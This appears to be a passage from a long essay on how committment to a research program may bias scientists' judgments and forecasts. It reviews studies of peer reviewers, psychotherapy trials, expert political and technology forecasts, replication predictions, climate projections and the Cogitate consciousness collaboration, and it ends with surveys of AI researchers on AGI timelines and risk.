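Suppose that 80% of studies are sound and report the truth, while the other 20% are flawed and report either result at random. A reader who gives a claim a 10% chance of being true then sees a study that supports it. There are two ways this could have happened:

- the study is sound and the claim is true: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- the study is flawed and happened to support the claim: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10

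The reader should therefore think the study is 0.10 / (0.08 + 0.10) = 56% likely to be flawed. For a reader who gives the claim a 90% chance, the 0.08 becomes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the study is only 0.10 / (0.72 + 0.10) = 12% likely to be flawed. Both readers have reasoned correctly, even though they disagree sharply about the same study.

Koehler made a Bayesian argument of this kind and concluded that his participants' ratings might be defensible. Some of Mahoney's numbers fit it too. A behaviorist who was 90% sure that rewards are harmless should have put the chance of a flaw at 20% for a study with no results, 12% for a favorable one and 56% for an unfavorable one. Recommendations should then have been similar for the first two and lower for the third. The averages roughly fit that pattern, at 3.4 for no results, 3.2 for favorable results and 1.8 for unfavorable ones.

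But the argument also limits how far the two readers can disagree. A study will support the claim 90% of the time if the claim is true (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) and 10% of the time if it is false. Both readers should therefore treat a supporting study as nine-to-one evidence for the claim, even though one of them thinks the study is probably flawed. The doubter should move from 10% to 50%, and the believer from 90% to 99%. MacCoun argues more generally that a conclusion based on a personal starting probability is defensible only if the reader assesses the strength of the evidence soundly.

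Under the same assumptions, one study for a claim and one against it should cancel out. Charles Lord and his colleagues tested something similar in 1979 with 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. Each student read one fictitious study that found capital punishment deters murder and one that found it does not. The studies used different methods, and the experimenters varied which method went with which result. Students preferred the study that agreed with them, and praised or criticized the same method depending on its result. They also reported holding more extreme views afterward, which the Bayesian argument cannot justify.

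The finding that mixed results push people further apart has held up less well than the rest. MacCoun's review found strong evidence that people, at least those with extreme views, rate studies more highly when the results support their views. The evidence that people move further apart was weak, because most later experimenters found this only when they asked people to judge how much their own views had changed.

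The results of a 1984 experiment are also hard to explain as reasonable suspicion. Lord and his colleagues asked people to consider how they would have judged a study with the opposite results, and the bias disappeared. Asking them to be unbiased had no such effect. Someone only applying the arithmetic above would still have found the unwelcome study more suspicious after the exercise.

Wanting a result also affects how people judge evidence, separately from expecting it. Peter Ditto and David Lopez told students that they had tested positive or negative for a fictitious enzyme condition, described as potentially dangerous. Those told they were positive were more than twice as likely to repeat the test, which could be sensible caution, but they also rated the condition as less serious than the other students did. *Of preferences and priors* reports four experiments with 4,010 people. Some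 participants rated a politically relevant study before learning its result, and others rated it afterward. Compared with the ratings made before, those made afterward were biased independently by participants' preferences and by their prior beliefs.

Mahoney's accidental error is the closest evidence of this kind from professional reviewers judging their own approach. Checking surprising results more carefully is sensible, because they are more likely to be wrong, but it biases a reader's count of errors unless the reader allows for the extra checking. Suppose that 100 favorable and 100 unfavorable papers contain the same mistake, and a reader catches it at the same rates as Mahoney's reviewers and discards the papers where they catch it. The reader keeps 75 favorable papers and 29 unfavorable ones, and may honestly report that most of the sound research supports their own view.

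### How biased ratings could become biased forecasts

None of these experiments checked people's forecasts against known outcomes. But a small bias in judging each study can grow into a large one over a career. For example, a doubter might give a rival's claim a 10% chance of being true, then read six independent studies, five supporting the claim and one against it. If each study shifts the odds by a factor of nine, the doubter should end up more than 99% sure that the claim is true.

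Now suppose that the doubter finds so many faults with the supporting studies that each counts as only 1.5 to 1, but accepts the contrary study at full strength. The odds on the claim start at 1 to 9, and the doubter multiplies them by 1.5 five times and then divides by 9:

(1/9) × 1.5⁵ × (1/9) ≈ 0.09

This is a probability of about 9%, so the doubter has become slightly more doubtful after reading evidence that favored the rival five to one. This can happen without any single judgment looking outrageous. Because the flaws a scientist lists may all be real, an outsider trying to detect the bias would learn more by asking how much each result changed the scientist's estimate.

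Ian Mitroff's interviews with 42 scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks come closer to this situation, because many of the scientists had views about the moon before the first samples arrived. He interviewed them repeatedly over three and a half years and published his results in 1974. All of them thought it naive to imagine scientists as emotionally disinterested. One said that shipping the entire moon to a certain colleague's backyard would not change that colleague's opinion of it. The three scientists whom their colleagues named as most committed to their own hypotheses changed their minds very little as the evidence came in.

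Mitroff's evidence is weaker than that from the experiments. Much of it is scientists' opinions of their rivals, and he had no independent standard for how much the rocks should have changed anyone's mind. The three most committed scientists also had reputations as some of the best in the program. Mitroff thought such commitment was useful to science, partly because it keeps people working on an idea through early setbacks. That is a reason to pursue an idea, but it doesn't make the idea more likely to be true.

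### Grant reviewers and work close to their own

Grant reviewers have to judge whether research will succeed before anyone has done it, so their task is closer to forecasting than rating a finished study is. A reviewer who works in the applicant's area knows more about it, but may also want that area to get the money. One NIH reviewer, a specialist in neurotoxicology, described thinking that "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science".

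Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, separated reviewers' knowledge of work close to their own from their favoritism toward it. In a hypothetical example, a committee with no close reviewer funds 15% of weak applications and 25% of strong ones. A close reviewer who is biased but no better informed might raise both rates, to 20% and 30%. One who is better informed but unbiased might change them to 10% and 30%, because knowledge helps strong applicants and hurts weak ones.

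An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), describes the method in detail. Li linked almost 100,000 NIH applications to the committees that reviewed them, and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. The committees have "permanent" members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who have similar qualifications but less influence. Li compared applicants reviewed at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. She held the total constant because good scientists attract more citations, so simply comparing applicants with and without close reviewers would have been misleading.

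Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Applicants for these grants often propose research they have nearly finished, so she looked for papers they published on the same topic soon after the review and counted how often other scientists cited those papers.

In the draft, each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation in quality. But committees also recognized quality better when a permanent member was close to the applicant, with a correlation between quality and funding more than 50% higher. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li estimates that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%. In the published paper, Li describes the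 advantage of expertise over bias as weak. It may be weaker still for a disputed program, because some of the later citations presumably come from the reviewer's own camp. A reviewer who predicts those citations well may partly be predicting what that camp will like.

Li's draft also includes a model of why a committee should listen to a biased reviewer. The committee gains a project's quality if it funds the project, and a fixed value U if it spends the money elsewhere. The reviewer gains an extra B when a project in their own area is funded, and so recommends any such project with an expected quality above U − B. If U is 60 and B is 5, the reviewer will recommend some projects worth between 55 and 60, which the committee would prefer to reject. The committee still does better by following the advice than by ignoring it, as long as the recommended projects are worth more than 60 on average.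 If B is too large for that to hold, the committee learns nothing useful from a recommendation.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found what looks like the opposite of Li's favoritism. They ran a grant competition on endocrine-related disease at an American medical school, with 150 proposals and 142 reviewers from the school. They randomly assigned 15 proposals to each reviewer, for 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs, and hid the names of the applicants and the reviewers. They measured how close a reviewer was to a proposal by comparing the proposal's subject keywords with those of the reviewer's publications.

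Reviewers scored the proposals closest to their own work about one point lower, on a ten-point scale, than the most distant ones. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more problems in a proposal, and that outsiders have more trouble seeing problems than merits. Scores rose steadily with distance from the reviewer's own work, whereas reviewers trying to hold back direct competitors should have marked down mainly the closest proposals.

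Very novel proposals also received lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by how many pairs of a proposal's keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature, and it was mainly the most novel fifth that scored lower. They could not randomly assign novelty, and they acknowledge that these proposals may be less promising. If the proposals are in fact at least as promising as the others, reviewers could undervalue a new research program without being committed to an old one.

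Much of the disagreement between the two studies probably arises because they measured closeness differently. Scientists who share all their keywords can still belong to opposing camps, but a reviewer who cites an applicant has at least found the work worth using. Li's committees also knew who the applicants were. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, examined 1,450 biomedical reviews in which the reviewers knew the applicants' names and rated their own expertise. The more expert reviewers were still harsher, so hiding the names cannot fully explain the harshness that Boudreau and colleagues found. But 90% of these reviewers considered themselves at least fairly expert, and Gallo and colleagues had no later measure of the applications' quality.

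Neither study recorded which research program the reviewers belonged to, so the evidence about commitment is indirect. Scientists seem to favor people whose work they use, but also to see the faults of their own specialty more clearly than outsiders do. A forecaster with both tendencies could overrate their own program's leading figures and still judge its technical problems better than anyone in a rival program.

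### The allegiance effect in psychotherapy

Scientists also produce much of the evidence about their own approach. In psychotherapy research, the allegiance effect is the tendency of trials to favor the therapy the investigators prefer. Lester Luborsky and his colleagues examined 29 comparisons of therapies in 1999 and found a correlation of 0.85 between the investigators' allegiance and the result. If that figure is right, allegiance can account for about 70% of the variation in the results.

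That figure is probably much too high as a general estimate. In 2013 Thomas Munder and his colleagues combined 30 earlier meta-analyses and found an average correlation of about 0.26, or about 7% of the variation. This is still large enough to matter, because differences between established therapies are often small.

Investigators can favor a therapy without being dishonest. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* suggests that when investigators are enthusiastic about one therapy, the therapists delivering the other may be less committed to it or deliver it less well. Many trials, for example, compare a new treatment for depression with supportive therapy, in which the therapist mainly listens and encourages. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* cites an analysis in which supportive therapy worked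 as well as other treatments once the analysts accounted for the investigators' allegiance.

The correlation does not show that allegiance causes the results. Yan Leykin and Robert DeRubeis objected in 2009 that investigators may prefer a therapy because earlier trials showed that it works, in which case later trials would favor it too. The results may also affect the measure of allegiance, because researchers often infer it from the trial's published report, which the investigators wrote after seeing the results. A team whose preferred therapy had just lost might well describe it with less enthusiasm.

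Munder and his colleagues tested the objection in two ways. First, they examined 79 comparisons from 48 trials of treatments for depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, and found that allegiance was more closely linked to the results in trials with weaker methods. We would expect this if allegiance affects results through poor comparisons, though an investigator who prefers a therapy for good reasons could also run a bad trial. Then in 2012 they looked only at comparisons between versions of trauma-focused therapy, which seem to be equally effective. If allegiance only reflected real differences between treatments, it should not have predicted the results of these comparisons, but it explained 12% of the variation. The treatments may not have been exactly equal in every trial, and researchers can't randomly assign allegiance to investigators. Still, the evidence now favors the view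 that allegiance causes at least part of the effect.

A scientist can read the literature fairly and still make a biased forecast, because the studies favor the approaches of the people who ran them. Members of a camp who rely mainly on one another's studies will share the error. One remedy is to have supporters of each therapy plan and supervise their own side of the trial.

Eidels (2023), in *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*, asks whether a finding carries the same weight when it supports the researchers' theory as when it refutes it. If the researchers' allegiance influences their results, the weight differs. Suppose that investigators who prefer therapy A report that A is better in 80% of trials when it really is better, and in 40% when it is not. Investigators who prefer therapy B report that A is better in 60% of trials when it is, and in 10% when it is not.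 A reader who starts out 50% confident that A is better should become 67% confident after a favorable report from A's supporters, but 86% confident after the same report from B's supporters.

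## Scored forecasts by scientists outside AI

Experiments on how scientists judge evidence show how their forecasts could become biased, but finding out whether the forecasts are wrong requires recording them and checking them later. Researchers have done this with experts in politics, medicine and social science, and found much misplaced optimism and overconfidence. It is harder to say how much of this comes from commitment, because almost nobody has recorded which research program the forecasters belonged to.

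### Tetlock's political experts

The best-known study of this kind is psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the mid-1980s to 2003, Tetlock collected about 82,000 probabilities from 284 people who made their living by analyzing politics and economics. A typical question had three possible answers, and the expert gave each one a probability. For example, a country's defense spending could rise, fall or stay about the same.

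Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which is how far a forecaster gives higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. Someone who gives each of three answers a one-in-three chance every time will be well calibrated if the answers turn out equally common, but will have no discrimination. The experts had some discrimination but poor calibration. About 15% of the outcomes they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. Simple rules that extrapolated recent trends did better than the experts, and specialists in a region were no more accurate about it than experts from other fields.

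Tetlock found that the experts' accuracy depended more on their style of thinking than on their politics. He used a questionnaire to place them on a scale between "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who combine many ideas and expect exceptions. The foxes had better calibration and discrimination. They also gained a little from knowing a subject well, whereas hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialty, apparently because their knowledge mainly helped them find more reasons to believe what they already thought.

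Tetlock also went back to experts whose forecasts had failed. Some said an outside shock had interfered, or that the event would still happen later. Others said they had almost been right. For example, people who had expected hardliners to keep control of the Soviet Union could point out that the coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded. Any of these defenses may be true. But experts whose forecasts had succeeded rarely volunteered that they had almost been wrong, so the experts as a group were holding bad news to a stricter standard than good news, much as Mahoney's reviewers did.

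For some questions, Tetlock had asked the experts beforehand how likely an outcome would be if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely it would be if a rival view was right. These answers imply how much an expert should change their mind. Suppose an expert is 80% confident in their own view, and says an event has a 90% chance of happening if that view is right and a 30% chance if the rival view is right. If the event does not happen, their confidence should fall to

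(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 36%

Experts who lost such bets changed their minds much less than their own odds implied they should, and hedgehogs, the experts who rely on one big theory, changed theirs least. A selection effect cannot easily explain this, because the experts had set the odds themselves.

There are two reasons to be cautious about applying these results to science. First, being a hedgehog is a way of thinking, which is different from being committed to a program. A person can spend a career on one approach and still think like a fox about its prospects. Second, scientists can repeat an experiment and often learn within weeks that they were wrong, whereas political events cannot be repeated. This difference matters less for forecasts about whole research programs. Someone who predicts that a program will fail may wait 20 years for an answer, with plenty of time to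 find excuses, and is in much the same position as Tetlock's experts.

### Optimism in technology surveys

Governments have often surveyed specialists about when new technologies will arrive. In a Delphi survey, organizers ask experts about a list of possible developments, show them the group's answers, and let them revise their own. *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) uses Delphi surveys from Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998, in which respondents rated their own knowledge.

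The more highly people rated their own knowledge, the more optimistic they were. Among those who rated themselves highest, people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or government. They were especially optimistic about whether an innovation would be achieved, how novel it was, and whether it could lead to a strong commercial position. Tichy attributes the specialists' optimism to their involvement in the work, and says they underestimated how hard it is to get a technology working and into use.

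This is what we would expect if people's stakes influence their forecasts, but Tichy compared the groups' forecasts with one another, not with what later happened. He could not yet have checked the Austrian forecasts against outcomes, because the survey's standard horizon was 15 years, according to *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003). The specialists may have been more optimistic because they knew about progress that others didn't. They may also have gone into business because they already expected the technology to succeed. Inside knowledge should matter most for the newest innovations, but the specialists' extra optimism was greatest for the least pioneering ones, which counts against that explanation.

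Scoring such a comparison requires returning to an old survey and establishing what happened, as *The UK technology foresight programme* (Brandes, 2009) did for experts' estimates in Britain. A score for the whole panel is still not enough to show that involvement biases people. Suppose specialists expect a technology in 2005 and generalists expect it in 2010. Tichy's data would look the same whether it arrived in 2006, making the specialists slightly too optimistic but much closer to the truth, or in 2020, making both groups too optimistic and the specialists worse.

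Tichy recommends panels that mix top specialists with people who know less about the subject. This is good advice even if the specialists are right, because a panel of only specialists would not show that other informed people disagree with them.

### Forecasts of experiments

Forecasts about experiments are easier to score than forecasts about technologies because experiments have a clear result and a date. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 cancer researchers about six attempts to repeat well-known experiments on tumors in mice. On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance that a repeat would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original, and a 50% chance that the effect would be at least as large. Five of the six repeats had reported results when Benjamin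 and colleagues scored the forecasts, and none of those five met either standard.

If the five repeats had been independent, each with a 75% chance of success, all of them would fail about once in 1,000 times. They were probably not fully independent, since one project organized them all and critics complained that it followed its protocols too rigidly. The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.40 overall and 0.55 on the question about statistical significance, both worse than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would have scored.

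Benjamin and colleagues recruited researchers who had cited one of the original studies or published similar work, and also asked them about studies outside their area. This allows a comparison between forecasts about work close to the forecaster's own and forecasts about more distant work, with closeness measured independently of the forecasts.

Forecasters gave probabilities of 75% or higher in 63% of their forecasts about studies in their own area, compared with 51% for other studies. Their Brier scores on statistical significance were also worse in their own area (0.61 compared with 0.52), although chance could just about explain this difference. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that researchers may be overconfident about what they know well, or more doubtful about other people's research.

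This is some of the best evidence that scientists overrate work close to their own, but it has a serious weakness because every replication failed. Anyone who was more pessimistic about everything therefore scored better, and the results cannot show whether the specialists would have been better at telling good studies from bad ones. The other studies were also not rivals, since a person who works on one cancer drug has no particular reason to want a study of a different drug to fail.

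Researchers closer to the topic were more optimistic, but those with more successful careers, as measured by h-index, were more pessimistic and more accurate. A person's h-index is the largest number h such that they have h papers with at least h citations each. Experts predicted statistical significance more accurately than a group of students and postdoctoral researchers, but not the size of the effect. Only about 6% of invited researchers took part, so these patterns may not hold for the whole field.

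Social scientists have made similar mistakes about their own subject. In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, Bowen (2022) analyzed predictions by 640 professionals in five studies. Several of the studies tested "nudges", small changes meant to alter people's behavior, such as reminder messages.

| Who made the forecasts | What they forecast | Average forecast | Result |
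|---|---|---|---|
| 90 practitioners | Extra gym visits per week from a nudge | 2.5 | About 0.2 |
| 24 professors and graduate students | Extra flu vaccinations per 100 people from text messages | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 237 behavioral scientists | Percentage-point increase in a behavior from a nudge | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 76 psychologists | Chance that a published psychology study replicates | 54% | 32% |
| 138 cancer researchers (Benjamin and colleagues) | Chance that a repeat finds a significant effect | 75% | 0 of 5 |

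In the remaining study, 213 economists predicted how hard people would work at a dull typing task under different incentives. They overestimated the influence of every psychological factor that Bowen examined. For example, they predicted that delaying payment by two weeks would lower scores by 71 points, but it lowered them by 25. In the three studies of nudges, predicting no effect for every nudge would have been more accurate than the professionals' forecasts.

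Bowen concludes that behavioral scientists overestimate how well behavioral science works, but he acknowledges that the general public may too, so commitment may not be the reason. Among the 237 behavioral scientists, those who had run the most nudge trials overestimated the effects of nudges by about 2.2 percentage points, and those who had run none by about 3.6. This difference may be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if optimism grew with the time people had invested.

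The largest collection of such forecasts comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post studies and invite people to predict the results before they are known. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analyzed the platform's first 100 projects, which had received 53,298 forecasts. They had results for 66 of those projects. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but their average forecast still helped predict which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in a study's field gave no advantage. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate.

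Specialists did no better or worse than other academics. If commitment were the main cause of the optimism, they should have done worse, though we would normally expect their knowledge to help. Their knowledge may have helped while a bias toward their own field canceled out the benefit, or neither may have had much influence because the results of new experiments are hard for anyone to guess. DellaVigna and Vivalt's comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that a specialist's confidence is a poor reason to trust a forecast. Past accuracy is a better reason, since people who did well on some studies tended to do well on others, and DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend giving those people's forecasts more weight.

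### Climate scientists and caution

Scientists' forecasts can err toward caution even when they might gain from dramatic ones. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, reviewed comparisons between past climate projections and later measurements, and concluded that scientists had more often erred toward caution, although skeptics have often accused them of exaggerating global warming to attract attention and funding. Most of the projections came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

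In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimeters a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimeters a year. Warming since 1990 had been in the upper part of the IPCC's projected range. The IPCC's first report, however, had projected more warming and a faster rise in sea level than occurred.

Brysse and colleagues call the tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They think it arises because scientists value restraint, and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one. Scientists also face harsher consequences for a false alarm than for underestimating a danger. In February 1992, NASA researchers warned that a hole could open in the ozone layer over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than they expected, and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused them of causing panic for political reasons, and a spokesman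 said that NASA would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

The IPCC's 2007 report shows how caution can affect a forecast. Parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than the available computer models had indicated. The scientists writing the report did not trust the models and could not agree on a replacement, so they assumed that ice would keep flowing into the sea at roughly its current rate. They projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimeters by 2100 and explained in the text what they had left out. Soon afterward, several individual scientists published estimates of up to two meters.

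The evidence for a general habit of caution is not very strong. Several of the reviews that Brysse and colleagues cite rely on much the same measurements, and about half of the years in the sea-level comparison came before the 2001 report, so it only partly tests a forecast. A committee that needs everyone's agreement may also produce cautious numbers even if its members are not cautious. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse that for many of the IPCC's scenarios, the scientists' best guesses were for worse outcomes than those in the report.

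If Shanklin is right, the published projections were not quite what the scientists believed. This is a problem for any study that scores public forecasts, because it can only score what scientists were willing to say publicly. They may understate what they expect in fields where a false alarm does the most damage to a reputation, and overstate it where bold promises attract funding.

### A test that two camps designed together

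The Cogitate project comes closest to testing the predictions of two committed camps. It is an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together and agree beforehand which results would count for each side. In 2018, its organizers began planning tests of two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who promoted adversarial collaboration as an alternative to what he called "angry science", advised the project.

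Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT), which Giulio Tononi developed, hold that consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself. They think the network responsible is mainly toward the back of the brain. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), whose leading advocate is Stanislas Dehaene, hold that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. They think the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is essential to this.

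*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an experiment in which 256 people viewed clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Researchers recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance scanners, sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields, and electrodes already implanted in the brains of epilepsy patients. Teams with no stake in either theory collected and analyzed the data. Both camps had approved the methods, predictions and pass/fail criteria, which Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) set out in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*.

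| Question | IIT camp's prediction | GNWT camp's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | Best at the back; adding prefrontal activity will not help | In the prefrontal cortex too | The back revealed both the type of picture and which way a face pointed. The prefrontal cortex revealed the type, but hardly anything about direction. Adding it did not help |
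| What happens while the picture stays on? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | A prefrontal burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Some sites at the back stayed active throughout. The prefrontal cortex responded when the picture appeared but not when it disappeared |
| Which areas become synchronized? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | The prefrontal cortex and areas that recognize types of picture, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither camp. An additional measure found the brief prefrontal link, but no lasting link at the back |

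The missing second burst was the most serious problem for GNWT. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded the predicted pattern, although the same analysis found it at ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method could detect it. The lack of lasting synchronization was the most serious problem for IIT, but this evidence was weaker because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas relevant to the prediction.

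In their published reply, the IIT camp said the results supported their overall claim that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness. They accepted that the data did not confirm lasting synchronization, but thought the small number of electrodes was quite possibly the reason. They also suggested that the synchronization might occur at a lower frequency than they had predicted, and objected that the analysts had included sites the registered plan would have excluded. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, supporters of GNWT have also published their own reading of the data. Ferrante and colleagues expect animal experiments from a separate adversarial collaboration to add to their findings. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for testing both theories in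 monkeys and mice.

The IIT camp's reply fits Lakatos's account, since its members kept their core theory and questioned parts of the protective belt, such as the electrodes and the frequency. Ferrante and colleagues had expected this and pointed out that the experiment tested where and when each theory places consciousness in the brain, details a theorist could change while keeping the rest. The complaint about electrodes is reasonable, since Ferrante and colleagues mention the same limitation. But both camps had accepted the methods before they saw the results, and the IIT camp might not have raised the same objection if the results had supported its theory.

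Some people outside the two camps did not accept the test either. Zimmer (2025) reports in The New York Times that 124 experts signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience and said the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. Hakwan Lau, who helped write the letter and has his own theory of consciousness, later said that the challenges did not seem to have affected either theory. The neuroscientist Anil Seth was more positive about the project, but thought the best one could hope for was that "other people may change their minds". According to Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025), Kahneman similarly thought that these projects could be worthwhile even if neither opponent changed their mind.

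In 1998 Christof Koch, who later became a prominent supporter of integrated information theory (IIT), bet the philosopher David Chalmers that within 25 years researchers would have found where consciousness is located in the brain. He conceded in 2023 and gave Chalmers a bottle of Madeira on stage. Koch had been too optimistic about his own field, but the error was hard to explain away because he had agreed to a deadline and an opponent who would hold him to it.

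### The forecast nobody has scored

Cogitate's published predictions show what each camp thought its own theory implied, but not how likely it thought either side's predictions were to succeed. A supporter of IIT could agree that the theory implies lasting synchronization and privately give it only a 60% chance of appearing in the data. Without those probabilities, nobody can tell whether either camp underrated the other's theory.

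None of the studies described here measured scientists' commitment to their own program separately and compared it with the accuracy of their forecasts about a rival program. If anyone has published such a study, it is not well known. Tetlock's bets involved rival views, but he classified people by how they thought rather than by how committed they were. Benjamin and colleagues measured closeness to a topic, but the topics did not compete with each other.

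Organizers of an adversarial collaboration could collect the missing forecasts at little cost. Before the data arrive, they could ask everyone involved, including the neutral researchers, for the probability that each prediction from each camp will pass. They could measure commitment by the share of a person's papers that rely on one theory. The difficulty is the number of predictions. Say a scientist gives every prediction from their own camp a 70% chance. With three predictions, the share that succeeds will typically differ from 70% by about

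√(0.7 × 0.3 / 3) = 26 percentage points

through luck alone. With 20 independent predictions, the figure falls to about 10 points, so a scientist whose predictions came true only half the time would start to look overconfident. A single project like Cogitate has too few predictions for this, but organizers could combine results from several projects.

Investigators could also check whether each camp understands the other. In *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, McQueen and Müller (2026) describe two projects in which they took turns as advocate and critic of each other's preferred theory. In one, McQueen had to write the strongest version of Müller's theory, under supervision, before he could object to it. If scientists had to do the same before forecasting how a rival program will fare, investigators could distinguish those who underrate the program from those who misunderstand it.

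## What AI researchers of different camps expect

Surveys of AI researchers can show how far apart the camps' forecasts are, but not whose are right until the outcomes are known. Most cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Survey organizers have seldom recorded each respondent's research program, so the available comparisons rely on rough substitutes, such as which conference respondents attended or what type of job they have.

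### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups with different leanings, conducted in the months after AlexNet's success in 2012. The survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. About 31% of the people contacted replied.

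| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that | Average chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
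| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |

People at the AGI conferences believed that AI research should return to its original goal of general intelligence. Their median date was only ten years earlier than that of the most-cited authors, but they were much more confident that superintelligence would follow. They also gave higher chances to both extremely good outcomes (28%, compared with 20%) and extremely bad ones. So they expected their subject to have larger effects in either direction, and weren't simply more optimistic about it.

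Müller and Bostrom also asked which approaches might contribute most, and let people choose several. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%. Artificial neural networks got 39.6%, faster hardware 37.3%, large datasets 35.5% and logic-based systems 21.3%. The leading AI systems now combine neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets, none of which a majority of respondents chose. But leaving out neural networks was not a prediction that they would fail. The groups gave similar answers, except that 46% of the AGI group and none of the most-cited authors chose whole brain emulation, copying a brain in software.

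People who favored different approaches did not expect high-level machine intelligence at noticeably different dates. This is weak evidence against bias, because a supporter of neural networks and a supporter of logic could both answer 2045 while each expecting their own approach to succeed first. Some answers were careless. Nearly 18% of respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but only two people said the chance of high-level machine intelligence would never reach 10%.

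Hubert Dreyfus, the longtime critic of symbolic AI, had given a keynote speech at the theory conference but refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey. He told them that even formulating such a questionnaire was biased. If many skeptics declined for the same reason, the published dates are too early. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got only three more answers, too few to show whether skeptics were underrepresented.

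### Whether existing methods are enough

For a report on the future of the field, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its community more directly about a research program, namely whether scaling will lead to AGI (AAAI, 2025). The survey received 475 responses, 67% of them from academia and 19% from corporate research. Seventy-six percent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

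In the same survey, about 62% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what is needed for human-level reasoning. However, only slightly more than 55% of respondents, roughly 260 people, chose to answer those questions, and 79% of them said that reasoning was relevant to their own research. They may be the best-informed people to ask, but researchers at a deep-learning conference might have answered very differently.

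The scaling question has no deadline, and the phrase "current AI approaches" is open to interpretation. AAAI describes "large reasoning models" as an active area of research. If such a model reached AGI after much more training, supporters of scaling would probably claim success, and skeptics could reply that the training method was new. TechSpot reported the result as doubt about adding computing power and data to current models, but the survey question was broader.

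Doubting that scaling is enough is also different from doubting AGI. In another survey of AI researchers, reported by Tech Brew (2025), 51% agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed, though the statement again gave no date. People who doubt scaling can also worry about AI's dangers. Stuart Russell, one of the best-known researchers warning about AI risk, has criticized the huge investments in scaling.

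*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compares safety researchers with other AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and asked people to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
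|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
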